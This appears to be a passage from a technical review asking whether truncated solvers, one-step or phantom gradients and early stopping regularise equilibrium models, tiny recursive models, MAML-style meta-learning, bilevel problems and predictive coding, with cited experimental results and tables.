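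Results on WikiText-103 also suggest that phantom gradients don't regularise the Jacobian effectively on their own. Without an explicit penalty, perplexity was 25.7 with phantom gradients and 24.0 with exact gradients. With the penalty, it was 24.4 and 24.5. If phantom gradients already regularised the Jacobian effectively, adding the penalty should have made little difference, but their perplexity fell by 1.3. However, the models with the penalty also placed their normalisation layers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

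Limiting the solver during training did not regularise the language model either. Without a penalty, perplexity rose from 24.0 to 26.0 when Bai and colleagues cut the solver from 30 steps to 20, and training diverged with 15. They attribute the divergence to extremely noisy gradients.

### Robustness to adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an image very slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) trained DEQs on CIFAR-10 to resist such attacks, using either exact gradients or unrolled phantom gradients.

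With exact gradients and a budget of eight forward and seven backward steps, the solver never came close to a fixed point, and the residual stayed above 75% of the size of the layer's output. The model seemed robust, with 80.0% accuracy under a standard attack, more than the 78.2% it achieved on unaltered images. The attack failed because it used the implicit gradient, which is wrong when the solver has not converged. Accuracy fell to 37.1% when the attack used a phantom gradient instead, and to 6.0% under an attack that needs no gradient.

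Phantom gradients did help the solver converge. With the same small budget, the residual fell to 4% of the size of the output, whereas exact training needed 18 forward and 20 backward steps to preserve the fixed point. When Yang and colleagues added explicit Jacobian penalties of various strengths to exact training with the small budget, the solver still diverged. The phantom gradient's stabilising effect in these experiments therefore doesn't seem to be equivalent to that of the explicit penalty.

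The phantom-trained model was also more robust under the strongest attacks. When each model averaged its solver states as a defence, the phantom-trained model was 47.1% accurate and an exact-trained model was 39.2% accurate. When they used only their final states, the figures were 42.7% and 36.7%. But the exact-trained model used 50 solver steps in each direction, while the phantom-trained model used eight and seven, which may explain some of the difference. The exact-trained model was also 4.5 points less accurate on unaltered images in both comparisons, which suggests that it had trained less well overall.

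### The one-step gradient in recursive models

The strongest evidence against shortening the backward pass comes from the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It repeats a cycle of seven network evaluations, six that update a hidden state and one that updates a draft answer. Each pass runs three cycles and backpropagates through all of the last one. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that this gradient includes all the hidden states since the previous answer update, while the one-step gradient of TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), leaves out most of them.

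Jolicoeur-Martineau isolated this change by training TRM with the one-step gradient on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, although the forward depth and number of parameters stayed the same. HRM scores 55.0%, so almost all of TRM's advantage disappeared. No other change in the same ablation table lowered accuracy by more than 14 points.

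A regulariser ought to help on this task, because training data are scarce, HRM overfits quickly, and using four layers instead of two lowered TRM's accuracy to 79.5%, even with fewer recursions to compensate. Yet the shorter backward pass did not improve generalisation. The table gives only test accuracy, so the one-step version may have either failed to fit the training puzzles or overfitted them.

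The HRM paper supports its assumption that the model's states reach a fixed point with a plot of residuals that shrink over time. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the plot came from a run with seven low-level steps in each of seven cycles, while the experiments used two steps in each of two cycles. Even in the longer run, the residual of the answer state was clearly above zero at every step, and the low-level state was far from converged where the one-step gradient would apply. When a state is still changing, the output can depend heavily on earlier steps, and a one-step gradient ignores that dependence. This may be why one step works for equilibrium models whose solvers converge but fails for TRM.

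Jolicoeur-Martineau also replaced TRM's recursion with a true fixed-point solver, which would have better justified the one-step gradient. Training slowed and generalisation got worse, so convergence alone did not solve the problem. Jolicoeur-Martineau mentions this trial only briefly, however, and gives no figures.

TRM's backward pass is still heavily truncated. Gradients go through seven of the 21 evaluations in a pass, and a puzzle can take up to 16 passes with no gradient between them. The ablation therefore shows that a two-evaluation gradient is much too short, but not that an untruncated one would be best. Sending gradients through only the last four evaluations of the cycle didn't improve generalisation. A longer version, with four cycles per pass and gradients through nine evaluations, reached 84.2%, but its forward computation was also longer. The configurations with the longest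 cycles ran out of memory.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, retrained TRM with a modified recipe. Averaged over two runs, its test accuracy peaked at 88.3%, then fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. Backpropagating through a full cycle therefore doesn't prevent overfitting, and a regulariser could still help.

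The regulariser that worked in their experiments was a change to the forward computation. Their model, STRM, has a single state and gradually mixes each new output into it. Phantom gradients use the same kind of damped step, but STRM also applies it at test time, with a different rate for each part of the state. Only the slower parts feed into the answer. Like TRM, STRM sends gradients through the last seven of 21 evaluations, and its accuracy peaked at 92.1% and ended at 91.2%.

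Without the gradual mixing, the network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. With it, training accuracy fell to 95.6% and test accuracy rose by 36 points. Regularisation should have this effect, and here the effect came from damping the state, with the length of the backward pass unchanged.

Glass and colleagues also trained two recent models that iterate towards a fixed point on the same 1,000 puzzles, and their accuracy peaked at 71.1% and 73.6%. The second model fitted the training set almost perfectly, and its accuracy on the test puzzles then fell to 14.7%. Both models had scored more than 94% in their original papers, one with far more computation and the other with five times as many puzzles. Iterating towards a fixed point did not protect these models from overfitting on small datasets.

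### What fully converged training prefers

Equilibrium models have an implicit bias even when the solver converges and the gradient is exact. If training can adjust both the slope a and the weight θ of the scalar layer, and the target is 10, many pairs of values fit perfectly, including a = 0 with θ = 10 and a = 0.5 with θ = 5. When both start at zero and the updates are small, gradient descent keeps (1 − a)² + θ² equal to 1. It therefore ends at a = 0.90 and θ = 0.995, where the weight is small and most of the output comes from feedback.

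Using a one-step gradient here does not change the result. It shrinks the derivatives for a and θ by the same factor, so training follows the same path more slowly. The preference for strong feedback comes from the equilibrium layer itself.

Large models show a similar tendency. Their solvers take more steps as training proceeds, which Bai and colleagues interpret as a drift towards effectively deeper networks. Wu Fung and colleagues, however, trained with one-step gradients and found that their layers stayed contractive on the batches they checked, although nothing in the method required it. Truncation may not be the reason, because *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) reports that training produced well-behaved layers with both unrolling and implicit differentiation, again without any term in the loss to encourage them. If an equilibrium model generalises better than an ordinary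 network, the cause may therefore be the equilibrium layer rather than the unfinished solver or the shortened gradient.

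## What does truncation change in meta-learning and other nested training problems?

Stopping the inner problem early acts as a regulariser in few-shot learning, where a network adapts to a new task from a few labelled examples. However, an explicit penalty works about as well. Stopping early has produced much larger gains in other nested problems, but these come from information that the inner weights keep from earlier in training.

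### A few steps from a learned start

MAML takes only a few gradient steps per task, and it meets the conditions under which early stopping helps in regression. Each task has only a few noisy labels, so the exact solution to the inner problem is unreliable. The inner loss has no regularisation penalty, and the outer problem provides a good initialisation.

Suppose the right value of one weight varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 1, and the value that best fits a task's few examples differs from the right one by an error with a standard deviation of 2. Each inner step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to the best-fitting value. The table gives the expected squared error for two starting points.

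| Inner steps | Start at the average over tasks | Start 3 away from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 8.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 6.71 |
| 12 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| Converged | 4.00 | 4.00 |

From the average, stopping after two steps gives a fifth of the error at convergence. From the poor start, stopping after two steps gives more error than convergence, and the error is lowest at about 12 steps. Stopping after a few steps therefore helps only if outer training has found a good start.

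*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) interprets the learned start as the centre of a prior over each task's weights. For linear regression, the stopped weights are exactly the most probable ones under the kind of bell-shaped prior that Ali and colleagues derived for gradient flow. The prior's variance in each direction is the noise variance v divided by the strength of the penalty that stopping early implies. After ten steps in the regression example, the prior's standard deviation is 3.2 in directions where the curvature is 1 and 0.23 where it is 0.01. Each extra step widens the prior, so the number of steps N controls how far a task can move the weights from their start.

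A Bayesian normally fixes the prior before seeing the data, but the shape of this prior depends on the curvature, and so on the task's own inputs. It allows large changes in steep directions whether or not the tasks differ there. Grant and colleagues suggest learning a matrix of step sizes, which would let outer training adjust the shape. For neural networks the equivalence is not exact, and the stopped weights need not be the most probable ones under any simple prior.

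Grant and colleagues also built a variant of MAML, called LLAMA, that accounts for the spread of plausible weights around the adapted ones. They tested it on miniImageNet, a set of photographs, where the network had to tell five new classes apart after seeing one example of each. LLAMA's accuracy was 49.4% and MAML's was 48.7%, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Both methods stop early, so even a clear difference would not have shown whether stopping early helps.

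### An explicit penalty in place of early stopping

MAML can't simply run its inner loop to convergence. In the example above, moving the start by 1 moves the adapted weight by 0.81 after two steps, but by only 0.005 after 50. At convergence the start no longer matters, so there is nothing for the outer loop to optimise. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) points out both this problem and the memory that unrolling needs, which filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 steps.

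Their method, iMAML, takes the learned start θ and gives each task the weights w that minimise

task loss(w) + ½α‖w − θ‖².

Moving the start by 1 along a direction of curvature λ moves the exact solution by α/(α + λ), however long the solver runs. In the example, setting α = 4λ gives an expected error of 0.80 at convergence, the same as stopping MAML after two steps. With more than one direction, the two methods shrink the weights differently, as ridge regression and early stopping do.

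*Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) describes how replacing the task loss with its linear approximation at θ turns iMAML's inner problem into a single MAML step of size 1/α.

The next table gives Rajeswaran and colleagues' test accuracies. Omniglot is a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The Hessian-free version of iMAML uses curvature to choose its inner steps, so it probably gets closer to the exact inner solution than gradient descent does.

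| Test | MAML | iMAML, gradient descent | iMAML, Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5 classes, 1 example each | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Omniglot, 5 classes, 5 examples | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example | 95.8% | 94.5% | 96.2% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | 48.7% | 49.0% | 49.3% |

Neither MAML nor iMAML is clearly better. iMAML with gradient descent does worse than MAML in three of the four Omniglot tests, and the differences on miniImageNet are far smaller than the error margins of about 1.8 points. Rajeswaran and colleagues took the MAML figures from its original paper and did little tuning. Their iMAML runs also stopped before converging, after 10 gradient steps on miniImageNet and 16 or 25 on Omniglot.

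The two versions of iMAML allow a more useful comparison, because they share the same penalty on Omniglot. The Hessian-free version did better in all four tests, by up to 1.7 points (with 20 classes and one example each). Linear theory predicts this, since early stopping should add little when the penalty is well tuned. But the solvers differ in more than how accurately they solve the inner problem, so this result is suggestive at best.

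Later work has not settled the comparison between MAML and iMAML. *Subspace Adaptation Prior for Few-Shot Learning* (2023) retrained MAML on miniImageNet and got 48.0% accuracy with one example per class and 64.4% with five, compared with the published 48.7% and 63.2%. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between MAML and iMAML. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) includes both methods in its Omniglot comparison but copies their scores from the original papers.

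Shortening iMAML's backward pass lowered accuracy in one re-run. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) trained iMAML on Omniglot with different approximations to the inverse Hessian. With one example per class, conjugate gradient gave 96% accuracy and the truncated Neumann series 91%. With five examples, the figures were 98% and 97%. Truncating the series did more harm with one example per class, although a regulariser should help most when labels are scarcest.

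Extra inner steps at test time do not always cause overfitting either. Ramzi and colleagues found that extra steps helped on sine waves, and *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) found almost no change between 1 and 32 steps on a synthetic benchmark.

### When the inner problem is a noisy regression

Early stopping also has theoretical support in some nested problems outside few-shot learning. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) studies a bilevel problem (one with an inner and an outer level) in which a very wide inner network learns to predict targets set by the outer parameters. The exact inner solution is the average target for each input, which the network has to estimate from n noisy examples.

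If the inner training stops at time n^γ, with

γ = (p + 1)/(s(p + 1) + p),

the network's error shrinks about as fast with n as any method can achieve. Here p is the number of input dimensions and s measures how smooth the target function is. The right stopping time grows with the amount of data. With p = 2 and s = 0.7, for example, 256 times as many examples require about 58 times as much inner training.

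Any error in the inner network carries over to the hypergradient, and further outer updates can't remove it. A good stopping time therefore also improves the outer solution. In simulations, the remaining outer gradient shrank with n at the predicted rate.

The theorem does not show that stopping early is better than converging. El Khoury and colleagues acknowledge that networks that fit their data perfectly can also generalise well, but they leave that case aside. They also assume a network so wide that its internal features hardly change during training. When they let the features change, error on new data was lowest if both trained networks (one for the inner problem and one for the outer regression) began with small weights, which is an effect of initialisation rather than of when training stops.

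### Which solution a truncated gradient selects

Vicol and colleagues study nested problems in which many settings of the outer parameters fit equally well, so the training method determines which one results. They first analyse cold starts, which reset the inner weights before every outer update and then train them to convergence. The outer parameters end at the perfect solution closest to where they began if both losses are convex and quadratic, the inner weights start at zero, and the gradients are exact. If the outer parameters also start at zero, this is called the minimum-norm solution.

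Truncating the hypergradient leads to a different solution because it gives too little weight to shallow directions of the inner loss, as in the damping result. In one of Vicol and colleagues' examples, the original data are a single point with value 1 at x = 1. The inner problem fits a straight line to two learned points, at x = 0 and x = 2, whose heights u₁ and u₂ are the outer parameters. The line passes through the original point whenever u₁ + u₂ = 2.

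The table shows where training ends if both heights start at zero and the Neumann series uses a step size of 0.1.

| Terms K | u₁ | u₂ | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 + 0.50x |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 0.64 + 0.36x |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 + 0.10x |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The line in every row fits the original point perfectly, but the lines make different predictions elsewhere. The exact gradient generalises best if the true function is constant, while the one-term gradient generalises best if it is 0.5 + 0.5x. Truncation acts as an implicit bias here, but whether it improves predictions depends on the function that generated the data.

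Vicol and colleagues ran a larger version, which they call anti-distillation, with 13 learned points and one original point. The inner model was a sum of waves, scaled so that slow waves were easier to fit than fast ones. With few terms in the series, training relied mostly on slow waves, which favour smooth curves, but the learned points ended further from their starting heights. Truncation therefore did not make the solution simpler by every measure. Replacing the series with truncated conjugate gradient gave very different learned points, so the bias depends on the linear solver as well as on how early it stops. Vicol and colleagues did not test these solutions on held-out data.

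### What warm starts store

Cold starts take a lot of compute, since each outer update in these experiments needs between 1,000 and 10,000 inner steps. Most large applications instead use warm starts, which continue from the previous inner weights, often for only a few steps. The usual reason is speed, and Mehmood and colleagues cite evidence that warm starts greatly reduce the number of inner steps needed for a given accuracy. In overparametrised problems, however, warm starts also change what the model learns.

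Vicol and colleagues showed this with dataset distillation, which compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples. The inner problem is to train a classifier on the synthetic examples alone. The outer problem is to adjust those examples so that the classifier does well on the original data. In the MNIST runs, the original data were 10,000 images and the classifier was linear. With one synthetic image, the outer parameters were its 784 pixels and a ten-number label that could mix several classes.

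The table gives accuracy on the original data. For the last column, Vicol and colleagues trained a new classifier from scratch on the synthetic images from the warm-started run.

| Dataset | Synthetic images | Cold start | Warm start | Retrained after warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 30.7% | 90.8% | 12.9% |
| MNIST | 10 | 89.1% | 97.5% | 17.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 33.2% | 88.2% | 7.0% |
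| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 17.6% | 50.3% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.9% | 59.8% | 8.9% |

On MNIST, a warm start with one image gave three times the accuracy of a cold start. But a new classifier trained on the final image scored only 12.9%, when guessing would give about 10%. The warm-started classifier had learned from every version of the image during training, while the new classifier saw only the last one.

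The changing labels show how this happened. In the cold-started run, the label soon settled on a mixture of three classes, which fits an accuracy of about 30% on ten classes. In the warm-started run, different classes dominated the label at different times, so the classifier learned all ten digits in turn from a single image slot.

A model with two weights shows why warm-started inner weights retain information from earlier examples. Suppose one synthetic example requires the first weight to be 1 and leaves the second free, and a later example does the reverse. A cold start from (0, 0) gives (1, 0) for the first example and (0, 1) for the second. A warm start reaches (1, 0) and then (1, 1), which satisfies both. A new model trained only on the second example also reaches (0, 1), so it lacks the information from the first.

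This memory does not depend on truncation. In the two-weight model, the solver reaches a solution to every inner problem, yet the warm-started weights still depend on earlier problems. If the solver covered only half the distance each time, the weights would also approach (1, 1) as the two examples alternated, but more slowly. The memory comes from carrying weights over between problems that have many solutions. Vicol and colleagues show that when the inner problem has a single solution, a warm start run to convergence gives the same result as a cold start.

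The gain in the table should therefore not count as regularisation. A regulariser makes better use of the same training data, whereas the warm-started classifier received much more information than one image can hold. The gain also shrank as the synthetic set grew, from 60 points with one MNIST image to 8 points with ten. The accuracies were measured on the same original data that the outer loss used, so they are weak evidence of performance on new images.

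A similar effect appeared when Vicol and colleagues learned a data augmentation, a transformation of the training images, for a classifier with only 50 training examples. On MNIST, validation accuracy was 84.9% with cold starts and 92.8% with warm starts, but 9.2% after retraining with the final augmentation. The outer loss used the validation set, so information about that set could leak into the classifier's weights and raise the score above what it would be on new data. This can happen wherever the two levels train together, including in graph structure learning, where a network learns the links of a graph alongside its own weights. Such leaks cannot explain MAML's few-shot results, because MAML returns to the shared starting weights before each task.

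### When the inner weights lag behind

A warm start can also do harm when the inner problem has only one solution. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) studies data reweighting, which weights each training example so that the resulting model does well on a small, clean dataset. The inner problem trains the model on the weighted examples, and the outer problem adjusts the weights. In practice the model and the weights change together, so the model lags behind the current weights.

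If the model changes too slowly, most of the example weights go to zero. Each update multiplies an example's weight by an exponential of its score, which measures how much that example would help on the clean data. When the model barely changes, the scores barely change either, so small differences between them compound. Two examples whose scores stay 0.1 apart end up with weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000 after 100 updates with a step size of 1. If the model changed faster, it would soon fit the favoured example, and that example's score would fall. Ivanova and Ablin prove that if the model is frozen and the weights converge, then in general the number of examples with non-zero weight is at most the number of model parameters.

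They tested this on 8,000 MNIST images, 90% of them with wrong labels, and varied the ratio between the outer and inner learning rates. With ratios from 0.1 to 100, validation accuracy was close to that of a model trained on only the 800 correctly labelled images. At much higher ratios, nearly all the example weights fell to zero and accuracy dropped. In the most extreme case, only one image had a nonzero weight, but the model did far better than it could have by training on that image alone, because it retained what it had learned before the other weights reached zero.

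Leaving the inner loop unfinished therefore did no harm over a wide range of ratios but was damaging beyond it, and there was no sign that it improved accuracy. It did save time, since training at a ratio of 0.1 took about 1,000 times longer than at 100.

The length of the inner loop has a similarly weak effect on learned loss functions. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (2023) tested 1 to 20 inner steps when learning a loss for a CIFAR-10 classifier; 20 was the most that would fit on a consumer graphics card. More steps improved the results only marginally, and the paper attributes the remaining shortfall to short-horizon bias.

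## Do predictive coding and equilibrium propagation learn better before their activities settle?

In the most extensive recent experiments, predictive coding did best when its activities barely moved before each weight update, because the update was then almost the same as backpropagation's, so this result is not evidence of regularisation. Most of the advantages researchers claim for predictive coding require fully settled activities and concern learning speed. Equilibrium propagation depends on settling even more, because it learns from a small difference between two settled states.

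### From settling to a weight update

Let zᵢ be the activities of layer i, with the input as layer 0, and let fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁) be the prediction of zᵢ from the layer below. The prediction error of a hidden layer is eᵢ = zᵢ − fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁). For a network with L layers of weights and a target y, the energy is

E = ½(‖e₁‖² + … + ‖e_{L−1}‖²) + ½‖y − f_L(z_{L−1})‖².

Each settling step moves the activities downhill:

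zᵢ ← zᵢ − λ(eᵢ − Jᵢ₊₁ᵀ·eᵢ₊₁).

Here Jᵢ₊₁ is the Jacobian of the next layer's prediction, e_L is the output error, and λ is the settling rate (in earlier sections λ was a curvature). The first term in the brackets pulls a layer towards the value predicted by the layer below, and the second pulls it towards values that would better predict the layer above. After settling, the weights θᵢ of each layer change in proportion to (∂fᵢ/∂θᵢ)ᵀ·eᵢ. Simulations usually start from an ordinary forward pass, so at first only the output error is nonzero.

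Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026) illustrate the process in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* with a network of one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. All weights are 1, the input is 1 and the target is (−1, 1). The forward pass gives outputs of (1, 1), so only the first output is wrong. The energy is lowest when the hidden activity, h, is 1/3. The table shows the effect of stopping after different numbers of settling steps with λ = 0.1. Weight changes are per unit of learning rate.

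| Settling steps | Hidden activity | Change to input weight | Change to output weights | Change in outputs | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −2.00, 0 | −2.00, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −1.44, 0.16 | −1.64, −0.04 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.64, 0.25 | −1.20, −0.31 | 0.97 |
| Settled | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.44, 0.22 | −1.11, −0.44 | 0.93 |
| Backpropagation | 1.00 | −2.00 | −2.00, 0 | −4.00, −2.00 | 0.89 |

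The last column shows target alignment, Oliviers and colleagues' term for the cosine of the angle between the output error and the change in the outputs. A value of 1 means the update corrects the error without changing outputs that were already right. Backpropagation changes the second output most, relative to the correction it makes, and full settling reduces this side effect.

Alignment is even better with no settling, but only because the input weight doesn't change. Learning then happens in the last layer alone, which would be a poor way to train a deep network. Oliviers and colleagues point this out and conclude that more settling does not necessarily improve alignment.

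### The two limits

After one settling step, the input weight changes by −0.20, which is backpropagation's change multiplied by λ. In deeper networks, the first signal to reach a hidden layer is that layer's backpropagated error, multiplied by λ once for every layer it has crossed. So with very little settling, each layer's update points in the same direction as backpropagation's, though its size may be very different. Small enough updates still lower the loss, by the descent condition given earlier.

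Full settling leads to a different update. For linear networks, Oliviers and colleagues use an exact formula for the settled energy,

½·rᵀS⁻¹r,

where r is the output error of the forward pass. The matrix S is the identity plus one term for each hidden layer, which depends on the weights between that layer and the output. Backpropagation minimises the same expression without S⁻¹. In the example, S⁻¹ turns the output error of (−2, 0) into (−1.33, 0.67), and the positive second entry partly protects the second output from the change to the shared input weight.

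The settled energy is zero only if r is zero, so both methods have the same perfect solutions. Noisy labels make little difference to this. With a single output, S is a number, and the least-squares predictions minimise the energy for any value of S. Full settling therefore doesn't filter out label noise in such a network, although it changes the path training takes.

Stopping the settling early doesn't limit how closely the weights can fit the labels either. Training uses the unfinished activities for one weight update and then discards them. If stopping early halves every update, twice as many updates can make up the difference. MAML is different because the unfinished result of its inner loop is the network that makes the predictions.

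Alonso, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning*, relate the settled update to implicit gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent uses the gradient at the current weights. The implicit version uses the gradient at the weights it is about to reach, which is equivalent to choosing the new weights w that minimise

loss(w) + ‖w − w_old‖²/(2η),

where η is the learning rate. This is also called a proximal update, because the second term keeps the new weights near the old ones. It has the same form as iMAML's inner problem.

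Intuitively, settling brings the output closer to the target while keeping the prediction errors small, which also keeps the weight changes small because they are proportional to those errors. The equivalence is exact only when training on one example at a time, with specific weights on the energy terms and a learning rate in each layer that depends on the size of its input activities. A second theorem in *Understanding and Improving Optimization in Predictive Coding Networks* (Alonso, Krichmar and Neftci, 2023) drops the condition on the learning rates but still needs special energy weights and a further limit. In the same paper's measurements, ordinary settling also lowered the proximal objective substantially when η was large.

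An implicit step mainly makes training more stable. With learning rate η, an ordinary step along a direction of curvature c multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, and an implicit step multiplies it by 1/(1 + ηc). With η = 0.5 and c = 10, the ordinary step overshoots and leaves the weight four times as far from the minimum, while the implicit step covers five-sixths of the distance. In a shallow direction with c = 0.01, the two steps are almost identical. When both methods converge on a problem with one minimum, they reach the same weights, so implicit descent doesn't regularise on such problems.

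### Which benefits belong to which limit?

The best-known case for letting activities settle before changing the weights is *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024). In this account, called prospective configuration, a network first infers the activities that should result from learning, then changes its weights to consolidate them. Oliviers and colleagues summarise the claimed benefits as better learning from limited data, from one example at a time, and from a sequence of tasks in which new learning tends to overwrite old. They add that most of the evidence comes from small models.

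Oliviers and colleagues derived these benefits for linear networks whose activities had fully settled, and predicted that they should be largest when the network is deep, narrow or already trained. They then trained linear networks with 20 units per layer to reproduce a fixed linear map, after tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Predictive coding approached the true map in fewer training steps than backpropagation, with either one or eight hidden layers. It had a similar advantage in nonlinear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input images.

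The targets in the linear task contained no noise for a regulariser to suppress. The result shows faster learning from the same examples, which can lower test error when data or training time is limited. But this benefit comes from running inference to convergence, not from stopping it early.

The advantage may not depend on settling, though. Oliviers and colleagues proved that a linear network can have perfect alignment after any number of settling steps if each layer's update is suitably rescaled. For predictive coding, dividing the change to the output weights by the hidden activity makes the output change exactly (−2, 0) in every row of the example. When they trained on one example at a time, this rescaling helped little at first, so perfect alignment on each example doesn't guarantee faster learning overall.

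The benefits reported by Alonso and colleagues also concern optimisation. In their 2022 experiments, predictive coding tolerated a wider range of learning rates than backpropagation and converged faster with small batches, but only matched it with large ones. In their 2023 paper, they warn that predictive coding tends to get stuck in poor solutions without an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. They found that the updates to early layers were far too small. Innocenti notes in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) that researchers have not consistently observed the claimed advantages.

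### Why deep networks hardly settle at all

Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2026), in *ePC*, explain why the early layers change so little. In the usual simulation, the output error moves back one layer per settling step and shrinks by a factor of λ each time. The first signal to reach layer i is therefore proportional to

λ^(L−i).

Typical values of λ are between 0.01 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1 and 20 layers, the first signal to reach the earliest hidden layer is 10⁻¹⁹ times the size of the output gradient, if the layers neither amplify nor weaken it. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds away a change smaller than about 10⁻⁸ of the number it modifies, so activities in the early layers do not change for many steps. Higher precision removes the rounding, but settling remains slow.

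Goemaere and colleagues measured how long settling takes in 20-layer nonlinear networks already trained on MNIST. Standard settling needed more than 100,000 steps. With squared error, the signal took almost 1,000 steps to cross a single layer, because a trained network starts with a small output error.

A small residual is a misleading sign of convergence here, because activities that no signal has reached do not change and so look settled. The distance to equilibrium can exceed the residual by far more than in the scalar layer.

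The decay could also affect which examples the early layers learn from. Goemaere and colleagues suggest that only difficult or mislabelled inputs may produce output errors large enough to reach those layers. This would be the opposite of regularisation, which should make a network less sensitive to wrong labels. They did not test the effect directly.

Goemaere and colleagues treat the prediction errors as the unknowns instead of the activities. Their solver runs a forward pass, adds the current error at each layer, and uses automatic differentiation to send the output gradient to all layers at once. It then updates every error with the same rate λ, so the signal no longer shrinks from layer to layer. They proved that this solver has the same equilibria as the activity-based one. On a 20-layer linear network with a known exact solution, the error-based solver converged more than 100 times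 faster, although each step took 5 to 20% longer. However, its settling is no longer purely local, a property that makes predictive coding attractive for brain models and specialised hardware.

The table gives test accuracy for networks trained with squared error, averaged over five runs. VGG networks are convolutional image classifiers, and the number in each name is the number of layers. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

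| Network and data | Error-based solver | Standard solver | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, FashionMNIST | 87.02% | 88.01% | 88.79% |
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10 | 88.70% | 86.67% | 88.58% |
| VGG-7, CIFAR-10 | 88.98% | 77.79% | 88.94% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 76.40% | 90.04% |
| VGG-7, CIFAR-100 | 66.55% | 42.90% | 66.23% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-100 | 61.35% | 45.70% | 66.28% |

Neither solver came close to settling on CIFAR, so this does not compare settled with unsettled activities. The error-based solver took five steps with λ = 0.001. By Goemaere and colleagues' own approximation, its hidden layers then receive about 0.005 times the backpropagation gradient. Adam largely cancels a constant factor like this, so the 88.98% on VGG-7 is close to a result for backpropagation itself and is weak evidence about settled activities.

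The standard solver took ten steps on VGG-7, with a tuned rate of about 0.0023. A simplified formula in the same paper gives a signal at the earliest hidden layer of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the output gradient. Stopping early therefore seriously hurt learning here, and the standard solver's 77.79% probably reflects early layers that received almost no training signal.

On FashionMNIST the standard solver was a point better than the error-based one, a larger gap than the variation between runs. The standard solver had probably settled further, since it took 64 steps at a rate of 0.03, while the error-based solver took at most 64 steps at a rate of 0.01. Signal decay also matters less with only four layers. But backpropagation, which involves no settling, did better than both.

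### What tuning preferred

Goemaere and colleagues report that tuning consistently led to settings close to backpropagation. For the 20-layer networks, they searched over rates from 0.001 upwards and step counts from 4 upwards. The search selected the smallest rate and the fewest steps on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, with both loss functions. They restricted the search to keep the amount of settling above the level at which the method would become backpropagation, so an unrestricted search might have selected even less settling.

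This shows that less settling gave higher validation accuracy, but it doesn't show why. The search kept the learning rate for the weights constant while varying the settling, and each trial lasted only five epochs (passes through the training data). Full settling changes the size and direction of the weight updates, so it may need a different learning rate or longer training. Without training accuracy for each setting, we can't tell whether more settling caused overfitting or just slower learning.

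The tuned networks rarely beat backpropagation, as they should if a little settling regularised better than none. On FashionMNIST, the 20-layer network reached 87.9% with backpropagation and 85.0% with the error-based solver, though the latter figure varied by about three points between runs. The error-based solver's small leads on VGG-5 and VGG-7 are no bigger than the variation between runs.

### Depth and initialisation

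Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, addressed the depth problem by rescaling the weights. In standard residual networks, where each layer adds its output to its input, activities explode with depth. μPC keeps the forward pass stable by multiplying each layer by a factor based on the network's width and depth. A 128-layer residual network trained with μPC reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST in five epochs, using as many settling steps as hidden layers.

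A single settling step gave lower accuracy, and the drop was larger in deeper networks. This is largely because, after one step from a forward pass, the top hidden layer is the only hidden layer with a non-zero error, so only its weights and the output weights change. The experiment therefore compares training two layers with training more, and doesn't show whether a moderate cut in the number of steps would help.

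Even 128 steps don't train the whole 128-layer network. When Goemaere and colleagues repeated its first training step, more than 80 layers received no signal. These layers still pass the image on almost intact, so the network behaves like a 40-layer one with fixed preprocessing. Leaving layers untrained restricts what a network can fit, as some regularisers do, but it didn't improve accuracy in a similar case, the 20-layer FashionMNIST network. The standard solver left that network's first layers without a signal, at least at the start of training, and the network scored 84.9%, three points below backpropagation.

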